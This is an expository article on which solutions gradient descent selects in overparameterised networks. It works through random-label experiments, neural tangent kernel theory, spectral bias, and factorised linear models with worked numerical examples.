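# Which solutions gradient descent selects: the predictions of neural tangent kernel theory and singular learning theory

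## Many weight settings fit the same data

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the function it computes, until its outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings match the examples equally well, and these settings can produce different outputs on other inputs. The setting that training reaches usually gives good predictions on new examples. Neural tangent kernel theory and singular learning theory are both relevant to which setting that is. Neural tangent kernel theory covers extremely wide networks, and singular learning theory covers a learner that follows Bayes' rule. Practical networks have finite width and are trained by gradient descent, so the theories' predictions need to be checked against experiments.

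A network with weights w outputs f(x; w) on input x. The loss L(w) averages a penalty over the training examples, for instance the squared difference between f(x; w) and the correct answer y. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples kept out of training. A network generalises when its test error is also low.

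Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes parameter space, where each point is a list of weights, from function space, where each point is a function from inputs to outputs. The parameter-function map sends each list of weights to the function it computes, and many lists can map to the same function. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all its incoming weights and halving all its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes.

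An overparameterised network has enough adjustable weights to fit its training data in many ways. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the lowest-loss settings of such networks as connected surfaces rather than isolated points, and attribute this to rescalings like the one above and to swaps of hidden units. These rescalings and swaps don't change the network's predictions. A theory of selection is needed because other perfect fits compute different functions, which make different predictions on new inputs.

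### The random-label experiment

Learning theory traditionally advised avoiding this situation. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, summarises the advice as using a model no more expressive than necessary, because a model that can fit anything will also fit the noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this reasoning directly. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same optimiser settings.

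One of the networks was a small version of Inception, a convolutional image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights. Trained on the real labels with no explicit regularisation, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Trained on the random labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

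Memorising random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true ones, and the networks also fitted images of pure Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels without retuning. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the fraction, so the networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the rest. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network, though the comparison is rough because the architectures differ.

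Capacity is roughly how many labellings a model can fit. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, takes random ±1 labellings of the sample and averages the best agreement that any function in the model class achieves with them. If the class can fit them all, this average is close to 1 and the resulting bound on test error is trivial. More fundamentally, capacity depends on the network and the images but not on the labels, and both runs used the same network and images. Any bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that rests on capacity alone must therefore hold for both runs. The gap was 90 points on random labels, so the bound must be at least that large, which makes it useless for the real labels, where the gap was 14 points. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive an algorithm is to the replacement of a single example, also fails because it does not depend on the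 labels.

Explicit regularisation, meaning additions to training that discourage complicated fits, improves test accuracy, but networks still do far better than chance without it. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Adding weight decay and random cropping of the images raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy was 59.80% with no regularisers and 77.84% with all of them, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Most of the networks could still memorise random labels with regularisers on, although AlexNet with weight decay could not. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes from the experiment that regularisation is not necessary for good generalisation.

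This result still leaves room for a theory of generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that it undermines only bounds based on the architecture alone, and that an informative bound must also depend on something else, such as norms, priors, the geometry of the data or the training algorithm. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that generalisation does not need rethinking, because a very flexible model with a soft preference for some solutions over others behaves in just this way, and simple linear models reproduce the effect. That seems right, but it leaves open what the preference is in a given network and where it comes from.

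### Bias, update rules and the posterior

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over others that fit the data equally well. Some of this bias comes from the parameter-function map. If one function corresponds to far more weight settings than another, even a random search would find it more often. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training algorithm and its starting point, with no explicit penalty in the loss. The review *Deep learning* (2021) describes it as a bias that breaks the equivalence among all the models that fit the data. Identifying the implicit bias in a particular case requires studying the algorithm itself.

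Gradient descent repeatedly steps against the gradient of the loss, with a step size η:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but estimates the gradient on a random batch of examples. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the square of g:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

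Both averages start at zero, so at step t Adam corrects them to m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Then it updates the weight:

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The suggested defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001 and a stability constant of ε = 10⁻⁸. With ε = 0, multiplying every gradient by a hundred doesn't change the steps, because m̂ and √v̂ grow by the same factor. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign and size moves by about η at each step, however small that gradient is.

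A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to all weight settings instead of using gradient descent to reach a single one. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that each weight setting gives to the observed data, and rescales the product to sum to one. The result is the posterior, which determines how much probability each region of weight space holds.

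### One equation in two weights

A linear model with two weights, f(x; w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example are enough to distinguish these learners. Let the input be (1, 2) and the correct answer 5. Any pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly, for instance (5, 0), (1, 2) or (0, 2.5). These pairs form the line (1, 2) + t(2, −1), where t is any real number.

For the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, times the input (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent is parallel to (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), the weights stay on the ray (c, 2c), which meets the line of solutions w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 at (1, 2). With learning rate η = 0.1, the weights move through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves at each step. Every solution has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t), and its squared length, 5 + 5t², is smallest at t = 0. So gradient descent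 finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, even though the loss has no term that penalizes the norm.

That depends on starting at zero. From (3, 0) the weights move along (3, 0) + c(1, 2) and stop at (3.4, 0.8), the point on the line closest to (3, 0). Gradient descent never changes the component of the starting point that runs along the line, because moving in that direction doesn't change the prediction. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that for linear models with more weights than examples and a loss like squared error, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its start if it reaches zero loss. Step size and batch size don't change which fit this is, since each example's gradient is a multiple of its own input. The same paper shows that natural gradient descent, which rescales each step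 according to the current weights, ends at different solutions for different step sizes on a problem with this same input.

Full-batch Adam computes g on all the training data at once. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so m̂ and √v̂ are both twice as large for w₂. With ε = 0, each weight's step depends on the ratio of m̂ to √v̂, which is the same for both weights, so they move by equal amounts at every step. Starting from zero, they stay on (c, c), and if the run settles on a perfect fit, then 3c = 5 and the weights are (5/3, 5/3). This solution has a larger Euclidean norm than (1, 2), 2.36 against 2.24, but its largest weight is smaller, 1.67 against 2, and is the smallest possible for a perfect fit. This result is an instance of a lemma that Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved for Adam and two related optimisers in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient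 Methods in Machine Learning*.

Both qualifications, "full-batch" and "ε = 0", matter. If ε is much larger than √v̂, Adam effectively divides by a constant, so it becomes gradient descent with momentum and again converges to (1, 2). *Watch Your Step* (2026) notes the same effect in an earlier proof about classification, where ε eventually dominates the denominator. With a single example there is only one possible batch, but on larger datasets the batching can change the solution. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) shows this for Adam on one example at a time.

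Suppose the Bayesian learner has a standard Gaussian prior, with density proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2), and the data are free of noise. The likelihood is then zero off the line. On the line the squared length is 5 + 5t², so the posterior density is proportional to exp(−5t²/2), which is a Gaussian in t with mean 0 and variance 1/5. The posterior covers the whole line and is centred at (1, 2). This centre matches gradient descent's answer because both depend on the same squared length. However, a single draw from the posterior will almost never be (1, 2), and its first weight has a standard deviation of about 0.89. Adam's answer is at t = 1/3, where the density is still 76% of its peak.

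| Learner | Weights | Output at (2, 4) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 10 | 1 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 10 | 3.4 |
| Full-batch Adam from (0, 0), ε = 0 | (5/3, 5/3) | 10 | 1.67 |
| Posterior | centred on (1, 2) | 10 | 1 ± 0.89 |

### What counts as generalising

The last two columns of the table correspond to two meanings of "generalisation": low error on new data of the same kind as the training data, and behaviour on different data. All the solutions make the same predictions on multiples of (1, 2), so no test set of such inputs can tell them apart. On (1, 0) their predictions differ. Test accuracy, as in the random-label experiment, measures only the first kind of generalisation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the second with a video-game agent whose training levels always had the coin at the right-hand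 end. The agent had learned to move right, which was indistinguishable from going to the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

Implicit bias can also determine the error on new data of the same kind as the training data. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which the first input number is the correct label y, either +1 or −1, the next two are always 1, and each of the others is non-zero in only one training example. When most training examples are positive, Adam ends with the same positive weight τ on the first three numbers. A new example then scores τ(y + 2), which is positive for either label, so Adam classifies every new example as positive. Gradient descent classifies them all correctly. The problem is contrived, and *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) gives an opposite example, in which gradient descent predicts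 a single class and adaptive methods mostly predict the correct class.

A small norm also doesn't reliably indicate a good solution. Zhang and colleagues computed the minimum-norm fit to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Explaining the test error therefore requires knowing both which solution an algorithm reaches and whether that solution suits the data.

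### Two theories of the selected solution

Neural tangent kernel theory extends the gradient descent calculation to networks. In the two-weight model, a training step on (1, 2) moves the output at another input x in proportion to the inner product of x and (1, 2), because the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. In a network, that gradient also depends on the weights, and the inner product of the gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel. For very wide networks, suitably scaled, the weights move so little in training that the kernel stays almost fixed. Huang and Deng describe the result as kernel regression, a linear method for which one can calculate the whole training path, including the final function. They call this regime "lazy" because the network's internal features barely change. In the feature-learning regime, the features change substantially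 and so does the kernel, so the fixed-kernel calculation no longer applies.

Singular learning theory describes the posterior of models with degenerate minima. In the two-weight model, every pair of weights gives a different function, so a second example with an input in a new direction would shrink the noise-free posterior to a point. In a network, many weight settings give the same function, and more data cannot distinguish between them. The loss near a minimum is then not a simple quadratic bowl, and the usual large-sample formulas fail. Sumio Watanabe derived the formulas that replace them. Among settings that fit the truth equally well, the posterior concentrates, as data accumulates, where nearly optimal weights are most plentiful, which is where the local learning coefficient is lowest. Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD, and treats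 it as an open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

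## Neural tangent kernel theory tested on wide networks and image data

Neural tangent kernel theory identifies conditions under which the gradient of a network's output barely changes during training. Under those conditions, the network can be solved much like the two-weight model, and the theory gives a formula for the function that training selects.

### How a training step changes the function

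Take n training examples and the squared loss L(w) = ½ Σⱼ (f(xⱼ; w) − yⱼ)². Suppose the steps of gradient descent are so small that the weights move continuously, at the rate dw/dt = −∇L(w). By the chain rule, ∇L(w) is the sum over the examples of the error, f(xⱼ; w) − yⱼ, times the output gradient ∇f(xⱼ; w). The chain rule also gives the rate of change of the output on any input x, which is ∇f(x; w) · dw/dt. Combining these gives

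df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w) · ∇f(x′; w)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If the output on xⱼ is too low and K(x, xⱼ) is positive, correcting the error on xⱼ also raises the output on x. If K(x, xⱼ) is zero, the correction does not change the output on x.

Let u be the list of outputs on the training inputs, y the list of correct answers and H the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. On the training set, the equation becomes

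du/dt = −H (u − y)

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) prove this as a lemma in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. The equation is exact and holds at any width, but H depends on the weights, so the equation can't be solved without knowing how the weights change during training.

### Why the kernel stays fixed in wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, removed this obstacle for fully connected networks. Their networks start with every weight drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each layer divides its sums by the square root of the width of the layer before it. As the hidden layers widen, the kernel at the start of training converges to a deterministic function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

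A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ σ(bₖ · x)

where σ is the activation function, and bₖ and aₖ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit k. Each output gradient carries a factor 1/√m, so the kernel is an average over the m units, and the randomness of individual units cancels out as m grows. The same factor keeps every weight's movement down to about 1/√m. Moving one weight by that amount changes the output by about 1/m, and with m units the total change is large enough to fit the data. But no single unit has changed much, so the average that makes up the kernel hardly changes either.

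Jacot and colleagues' result assumes that the layers become infinitely wide one after another and that training time is finite. Arora and colleagues extended it to fully trained ReLU networks of finite width. They proved that if the layers are wide enough, the network's prediction on a test input will, with high probability, be within any chosen distance of the kernel formula's prediction. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples and several other quantities, so the guarantee applies to very wide networks.

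The word "lazy" describes individual units better than whole layers. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, in experiments with wide ReLU networks, the change in each hidden unit's activation vanishes as width grows, while the combined change across the layer does not. That fits the calculation above, since m changes of size 1/√m have a combined Euclidean length of about 1. This combined change is still small next to the layer's activations, whose length grows as √m.

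### The function at the end of training

When H is constant, the errors r = u − y follow the linear equation dr/dt = −H r. H is symmetric, so the errors split into independent components along its eigenvectors, and a component with eigenvalue h shrinks as e^(−ht). A component with eigenvalue 1 halves in 0.69 units of time, and a component with eigenvalue 0.01 takes a hundred times as long. Jacot and colleagues suggest this as a reason to stop training early, because the components still unfitted late in training may be mostly noise.

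If every eigenvalue is positive, all the errors eventually vanish, whatever the labels are. Jacot and colleagues proved this positivity for inputs on a sphere and activation functions that are not polynomials. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final function:

f∞(x) = f₀(x) + k(x) · H⁻¹ (y − u₀)

Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training, u₀ lists its outputs on the training inputs, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. When f₀ is zero, this is kernel regression, which selects the function with the smallest kernel-defined norm among those that fit the training data exactly. This function is the counterpart of the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm in the two-weight model.

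For that model, the formula gives the same results as the earlier calculation. The kernel is the inner product of the inputs, so H is the single number 1² + 2² = 5, and the kernel between (1, 0) and the training input (1, 2) is 1. With initial weights of zero, the formula gives an output at (1, 0) of 1 × 5/5 = 1. With initial weights of (3, 0), the model first outputs 3 on both inputs, so the formula gives 3 + 1 × (5 − 3)/5 = 3.4 at (1, 0).

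The example also shows how the initial function f₀ affects the final one. Training corrects f₀ at the training inputs, and the kernel determines how much those corrections change it at other inputs. Any part of f₀ left uncorrected stays in the final function. In an infinitely wide network, f₀ is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, so two runs with different random seeds can end at different functions even though their kernels are identical. To remove this effect, Arora and colleagues multiply the network's output by a small constant, which brings f₀ close to zero.

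### Output scale and lazy training

That multiplication also affects how lazy training is, because laziness depends on the scale of the output as well as the width of the network. If a large factor multiplies the output, a small movement of the weights is enough to fit the data, so the kernel changes little. This point is usually credited to Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, whose 2019 work St-Arnaud and colleagues cite for the term "lazy regime".

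Even a model with one weight can be lazy in this sense. Suppose the output is s(w² − 1), where s is a fixed scale and w starts at 1, and the correct answer is 1. The output starts at zero, and fitting the answer requires w² = 1 + 1/s. The kernel is the square of the output's derivative with respect to w, 4s²w², so training multiplies it by 1 + 1/s. It grows by 1% for s = 100, doubles for s = 1, and becomes eleven times as large for s = 0.1. Shrinking the output therefore makes the model less lazy, which is why the width in Arora and colleagues' theorem has to grow as their multiplier shrinks. Small initial weights can also take a network out of the lazy regime.

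Whether a finite network is lazy or feature-learning thus depends on more than its size. Experimenters can move the same architecture between the two regimes by rescaling its output, so they can control whether the theory's assumption holds.

### Spectral bias and task-model alignment

The formula for the final function gives the solution for each dataset, but theorists use the kernel's eigenfunctions to see what kinds of function the kernel favours. An eigenfunction is a function φ for which averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the distribution of inputs x′ gives φ(x) multiplied by a number λ, the eigenvalue. Any target that the kernel can express is a sum of eigenfunctions, each multiplied by a coefficient. In the squared norm that kernel regression minimises, each component contributes its squared coefficient divided by λ, so a component of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue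 is small.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, calculated how this preference affects the error on new data. Averaged over random training sets, kernel regression recovers a share λ/(λ + κ) of each component of the target, where λ is the component's eigenvalue and κ is a threshold that is the same for all components. When the fit to the data is exact, κ takes the value that makes the shares add up to n, the number of training examples. Adding examples therefore lowers κ, and the regression recovers the components in order of their eigenvalues, largest first. This is the same spectral bias that appears over training time in the exponential decay of the errors.

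Whether the bias helps depends on the target. Canatar and colleagues measure "task-model alignment" by the cumulative power C(ρ), the share of the target's squared size that lies in the ρ eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. If C rises quickly, a few examples are enough to learn the target. They tested this with the NTK of a two-layer network on two MNIST tasks, separating 0s from 1s and separating 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two sets of images, but C rose faster for 0s and 1s, and so did accuracy as examples were added. For both tasks, the predicted curves of test error against number of training examples closely matched the measured ones.

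This is a good test of the error formula, but a weaker test of alignment as an explanation. The theorem linking C to the error applies to two targets on the same inputs. Here the inputs differ as well, so Canatar and colleagues call the explanation heuristic. To apply the formula, they also had to compute the eigenfunctions numerically and express the true labels in terms of them.

Alignment explains the random-label experiment, at least for kernels. A kernel with positive eigenvalues can fit any labels, but random labels, unlike many true labels, don't concentrate their power in the kernel's leading eigenfunctions, so fitting them gives no useful predictions on new images. The theory also predicts when more data will increase test error. Canatar and colleagues found that with noisy labels, test error can rise and then fall as examples are added. It rises because the fit becomes more sensitive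 to which examples are in the training set.

### Predicting the eigenvalues from the data

Computing eigenfunctions numerically gives the right curves but little insight into why one function comes before another. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) proposes an explicit formula for the eigenfunctions of rotation-invariant kernels, whose values don't change when the same rotation acts on both inputs. The NTKs of infinitely wide fully connected networks are rotation-invariant.

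The formula uses two sets of numbers. The data variances γ₁, γ₂, … say how widely the inputs spread along each of their principal directions. The level coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, … describe the kernel. On inputs of equal length, it is a sum of terms c_ℓ (x · x′)^ℓ / ℓ!, so c_ℓ gives the strength of its degree-ℓ part. The eigenvalue is then

λ_α = c_|α| ∏ᵢ γᵢ^αᵢ

where α lists the power of each principal coordinate in a polynomial and |α| is the total degree. The matching eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, which are ordinary powers with lower-degree terms subtracted so that, on Gaussian data, different polynomials are uncorrelated.

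The case of a single input x with variance γ and a wide Gaussian kernel shows where the formula comes from. The kernel behaves like an inner product of the features 1, x, x², x³ and so on, each weighted much less than the one before. The largest component is the constant, and the next is x. The x² feature overlaps with the constant because its average is γ rather than zero. Subtracting this overlap leaves x² − γ, the Hermite polynomial of degree two. Its eigenvalue is proportional to γ², with one factor of γ for each factor of x in x².

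Suppose the data have variances 0.5 and 0.1 in two directions, and all level coefficients equal 1. Let z₁ and z₂ be the coordinates in these directions, each divided by its standard deviation.

| Leading term | Eigenvalue | Lazy training time relative to z₁ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| z₁² | 0.5² = 0.25 | 2 |
| z₁³ | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 4 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 5 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 10 |
| z₂² | 0.1² = 0.01 | 50 |

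The squared and cubic terms in the strong direction both come before the linear term in the weak direction. "Simple functions first" is therefore a poor summary of spectral bias if "simple" means low degree. The order also depends on the kernel. If c₂ were less than 0.4 times c₁, the linear term in the weak direction would come before the squared term in the strong one. The example illustrates only the ordering rule, because the formula is accurate when γ₁c_(ℓ+1) is much smaller than c_ℓ, and here it is half of c_ℓ.

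Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limits, very wide Gaussian kernels and kernels whose level coefficients fall off very quickly. On real data, the formula is a conjecture to be tested. Predicting a learning curve also requires assuming that the kernel depends only on the inner product of its inputs, that the measured coefficients of the target are correct, that the kernel's features behave like Gaussian variables, and that the sample is large enough for the error formula to apply.

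The predictions matched measured curves well on three image collections: CIFAR-5m, which has over five million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10; SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers; and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Some targets were single polynomials of the image coordinates, and others were real distinctions between images, such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd digits. Predictions that ignored the differences in variance between directions were clearly wrong, so the theory needs to account for the shape of the data cloud.

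Predicting the outcome still requires labels as well as images. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled examples to find the target's coefficients, and for several kernels they first rescaled the images to equal length and partly evened out the variances. They computed the curves for real distinctions with Gaussian and Laplace kernels, but tested the NTK of a ReLU network on synthetic targets. The predictions stopped matching the results when the kernel was too narrow or, for the ReLU NTK and the Laplace kernel, when a few directions held most of the variance. The match was worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and worse still on a table of mushroom characteristics, because those data are less Gaussian.

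### Exact kernels against finite networks

The curves above describe kernel regression. Whether they also describe practical networks depends on how closely those networks follow their kernels. Arora and colleagues tested this in 2019 by finding an efficient way to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They compared it on CIFAR-10 with finite networks of the same design, with 1,024 channels per layer. Neither used data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image before the final layer.

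| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

At three layers the kernels were more accurate, though the plain three-layer network never fully fitted its training data. With more depth the networks were more accurate than the kernels, by 11 percentage points for the plain 21-layer design and by about 6 points when comparing the best pooled network with the best pooled kernel. The best kernel still reached 77%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so much of the accuracy is available without any change in the kernel. Network design also matters in much the same way for both, as pooling improved every kernel by at least 6 points.

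The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the fixed-kernel regime probably can't fully explain the success of networks. Feature learning is the most obvious explanation for the gap, particularly because they multiplied the networks' outputs by 0.05, which encourages it. But the networks also took finite steps on random batches, while the kernel formula assumes infinitely small steps on all the data. Later evidence is also mixed. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which kernels often outperformed finite networks but usually did worse than conventional convolutional ones.

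Depth also seems to help networks more than it helps kernels. In the plain design, the network gained more than 15 points between three and 21 layers, while its kernel scored slightly lower at 21 layers than at three. For fully connected networks, the infinite-width predictor stops depending on the data as depth goes to infinity, so very deep kernels might be expected to perform poorly. But St-Arnaud and colleagues show that the predictor can remain useful if depth and stopping time grow at suitable rates with the size of the dataset.

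### The kernel after training

If training changes the kernel, one can recompute it afterward and test whether the new kernel accounts for the network's predictions. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, did this with a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportion of each chemical element in the material. They ran kernel regression with the NTK at the trained weights and again with the NTK at the initial weights.

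The network's mean error was 2.11 kelvins, compared with 2.24 for the trained kernel and 21.7 for the untrained kernel. Training also changed which materials were similar under the kernel. Before training, the kernel's distances largely followed chemical composition. Afterwards, CeCoIn₅ was close to YbRh₂Si₂. The two materials have no elements in common, but both show unusual electronic behaviour that was not among the training labels.

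The first two errors are close, which suggests that the trained kernel captures most of what the network learned. The size of the gap to the untrained kernel deserves less weight because that kernel is a very weak baseline. The mean transition temperature is about 17.5 kelvins, so always predicting zero would give a smaller error than the untrained kernel did. Kaplan and colleagues also do not state whether the errors were measured on materials held out of training.

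The fixed-kernel theory can make predictions before training starts because the initial kernel follows from the architecture. The trained kernel can only be computed after training, and it already contains information from the labels. So even if its success is taken at face value, the trained kernel describes the selected function well but doesn't explain why training selected it. A fixed kernel may be more useful when training starts from weights that already encode good features, which is the idea behind kernel-based explanations of fine-tuning.

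### The learning order outside the lazy regime

The fixed kernel might still predict the order in which feature-learning networks learn different functions, even when it gets their final accuracy wrong. Karkada and colleagues tested this on ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, scaled so that their features would change. They trained a separate network on each of many Hermite polynomials, using fresh examples at every step, and recorded how long each took to reduce the squared error to 0.1. The inputs were either Gaussian data with 200 coordinates or CIFAR-5m images. The first-layer weights grew along the input directions that the target used, which confirmed that the features were changing.

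The eigenvalue formula predicted the order of learning well on both kinds of data, but not the relative training times. Training time is proportional to 1/λ in the lazy regime, but in these networks it was proportional to 1/√λ. In the example with variances 0.5 and 0.1, the linear term in the weak direction would take about 2.2 times as long as the one in the strong direction, instead of five times. Feature learning so narrows the gap between easy and hard components without reordering them. The square-root relation held across changes in width, depth, learning rate, batch size and data variances, but rescaling the output changed it. Training time was again proportional to 1/λ in networks pushed towards the lazy regime, as the theory predicts, and roughly proportional to λ^(−0.4) in networks pushed far the other way.

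This is the best evidence here that kernel theory predicts something about networks that violate its central assumption. However, each network learned only a single polynomial, written in the principal coordinates of the data, so the experiment doesn't show that one network learning a mixture of polynomials would learn them in the same order. In a mixture, features that the network builds for an easy part could speed up learning of a harder one, and the harder part's eigenvalue doesn't account for this. Even when a network and a kernel learn targets in the same order, they may not need similar amounts of training, since fixed kernels fail on some targets that a network can learn by changing its features.

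## Factorised linear models started from small weights

A linear model whose weights are products of other weights is one of the simplest models that can leave the lazy regime. It computes only linear functions, so it can fit only what an ordinary linear model can. But its kernel changes during training, and this changes which solution gradient descent selects.

### Writing each weight as a difference of squares

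Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, replaced each weight wᵢ of a linear model with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and trained the factors uᵢ and vᵢ, which all started at the same value α. Every wᵢ then starts at zero, so α does not affect the initial function, only how strongly the factors respond to the gradient.

The earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, shows what difference this makes. Let r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 be the error and ½r² the loss. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the factors of the weight on input number xᵢ follow

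duᵢ/dt = −2r xᵢ uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2r xᵢ vᵢ

Each factor changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If T is four times the total of −r accumulated over training, then uᵢ² = α²e^(xᵢT) and vᵢ² = α²e^(−xᵢT). The weights are therefore

w₁ = 2α² sinh(T) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2T)

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Training ends at the T for which w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

When α is large (the lazy regime), a small T is enough. For small z, sinh(z) is close to z, so w₂ is almost exactly twice w₁ and the weights end near (1, 2), the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. When α is small, T must be large, which makes sinh(2T) far larger than sinh(T). So w₂ is far larger than w₁, and the weights end near (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

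| α | Final weights | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.49 |

Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version for any number of weights and examples. If training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

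For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, which gives the squared Euclidean norm. For large z, it is about |z| log|z|, and the logarithm varies so slowly that the sum of absolute values determines which solution gradient descent selects.

Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set many weights to exactly zero, which helps when the true rule uses few inputs. Woodworth and colleagues considered a target that depends on r of d Gaussian inputs. Up to constant factors, the small-α solution needs r log d examples to generalise well, while the large-α solution needs d. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel cannot reproduce the small-α behaviour, because it always minimises a norm that is quadratic in the function.

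### How small the start has to be

In the example above, w₁ ends at about 1.6α, so making α ten times smaller also makes w₁ ten times smaller. If the input were (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the two weights would grow at similar rates and w₁ would shrink only as α^0.18, so making it ten times smaller would require an α about 300,000 times smaller. Woodworth and colleagues showed that some problems need an exponentially small α, and suggested this as a reason why the small-start limit has been hard to reach in experiments.

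A polynomially small α is enough when each weight is a difference of cubes or higher powers, which corresponds to a network with three or more layers. The two limits are the same at every depth.

The relative sizes of the starting factors affect the solution only when α is large. If the factors of w₁ start at 2α and those of w₂ at α, the large-α solution moves from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), because the larger factors respond more strongly to the gradient. The small-α solution is still (0, 2.5).

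Gradient descent on a factorised linear model does not generally select the perfect fit whose factors are closest to their starting values, although it follows that rule in an ordinary linear model. Woodworth and colleagues calculated what the rule would select and found that it agrees with gradient descent only in both limits of α. As α falls, the rule's solution approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values much faster than gradient descent's does. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) found that training does select the closest zero-loss solution in networks whose units square their inputs. However, those solutions differ only by a rotation of the weights and compute the same function, so the selection does not affect predictions.

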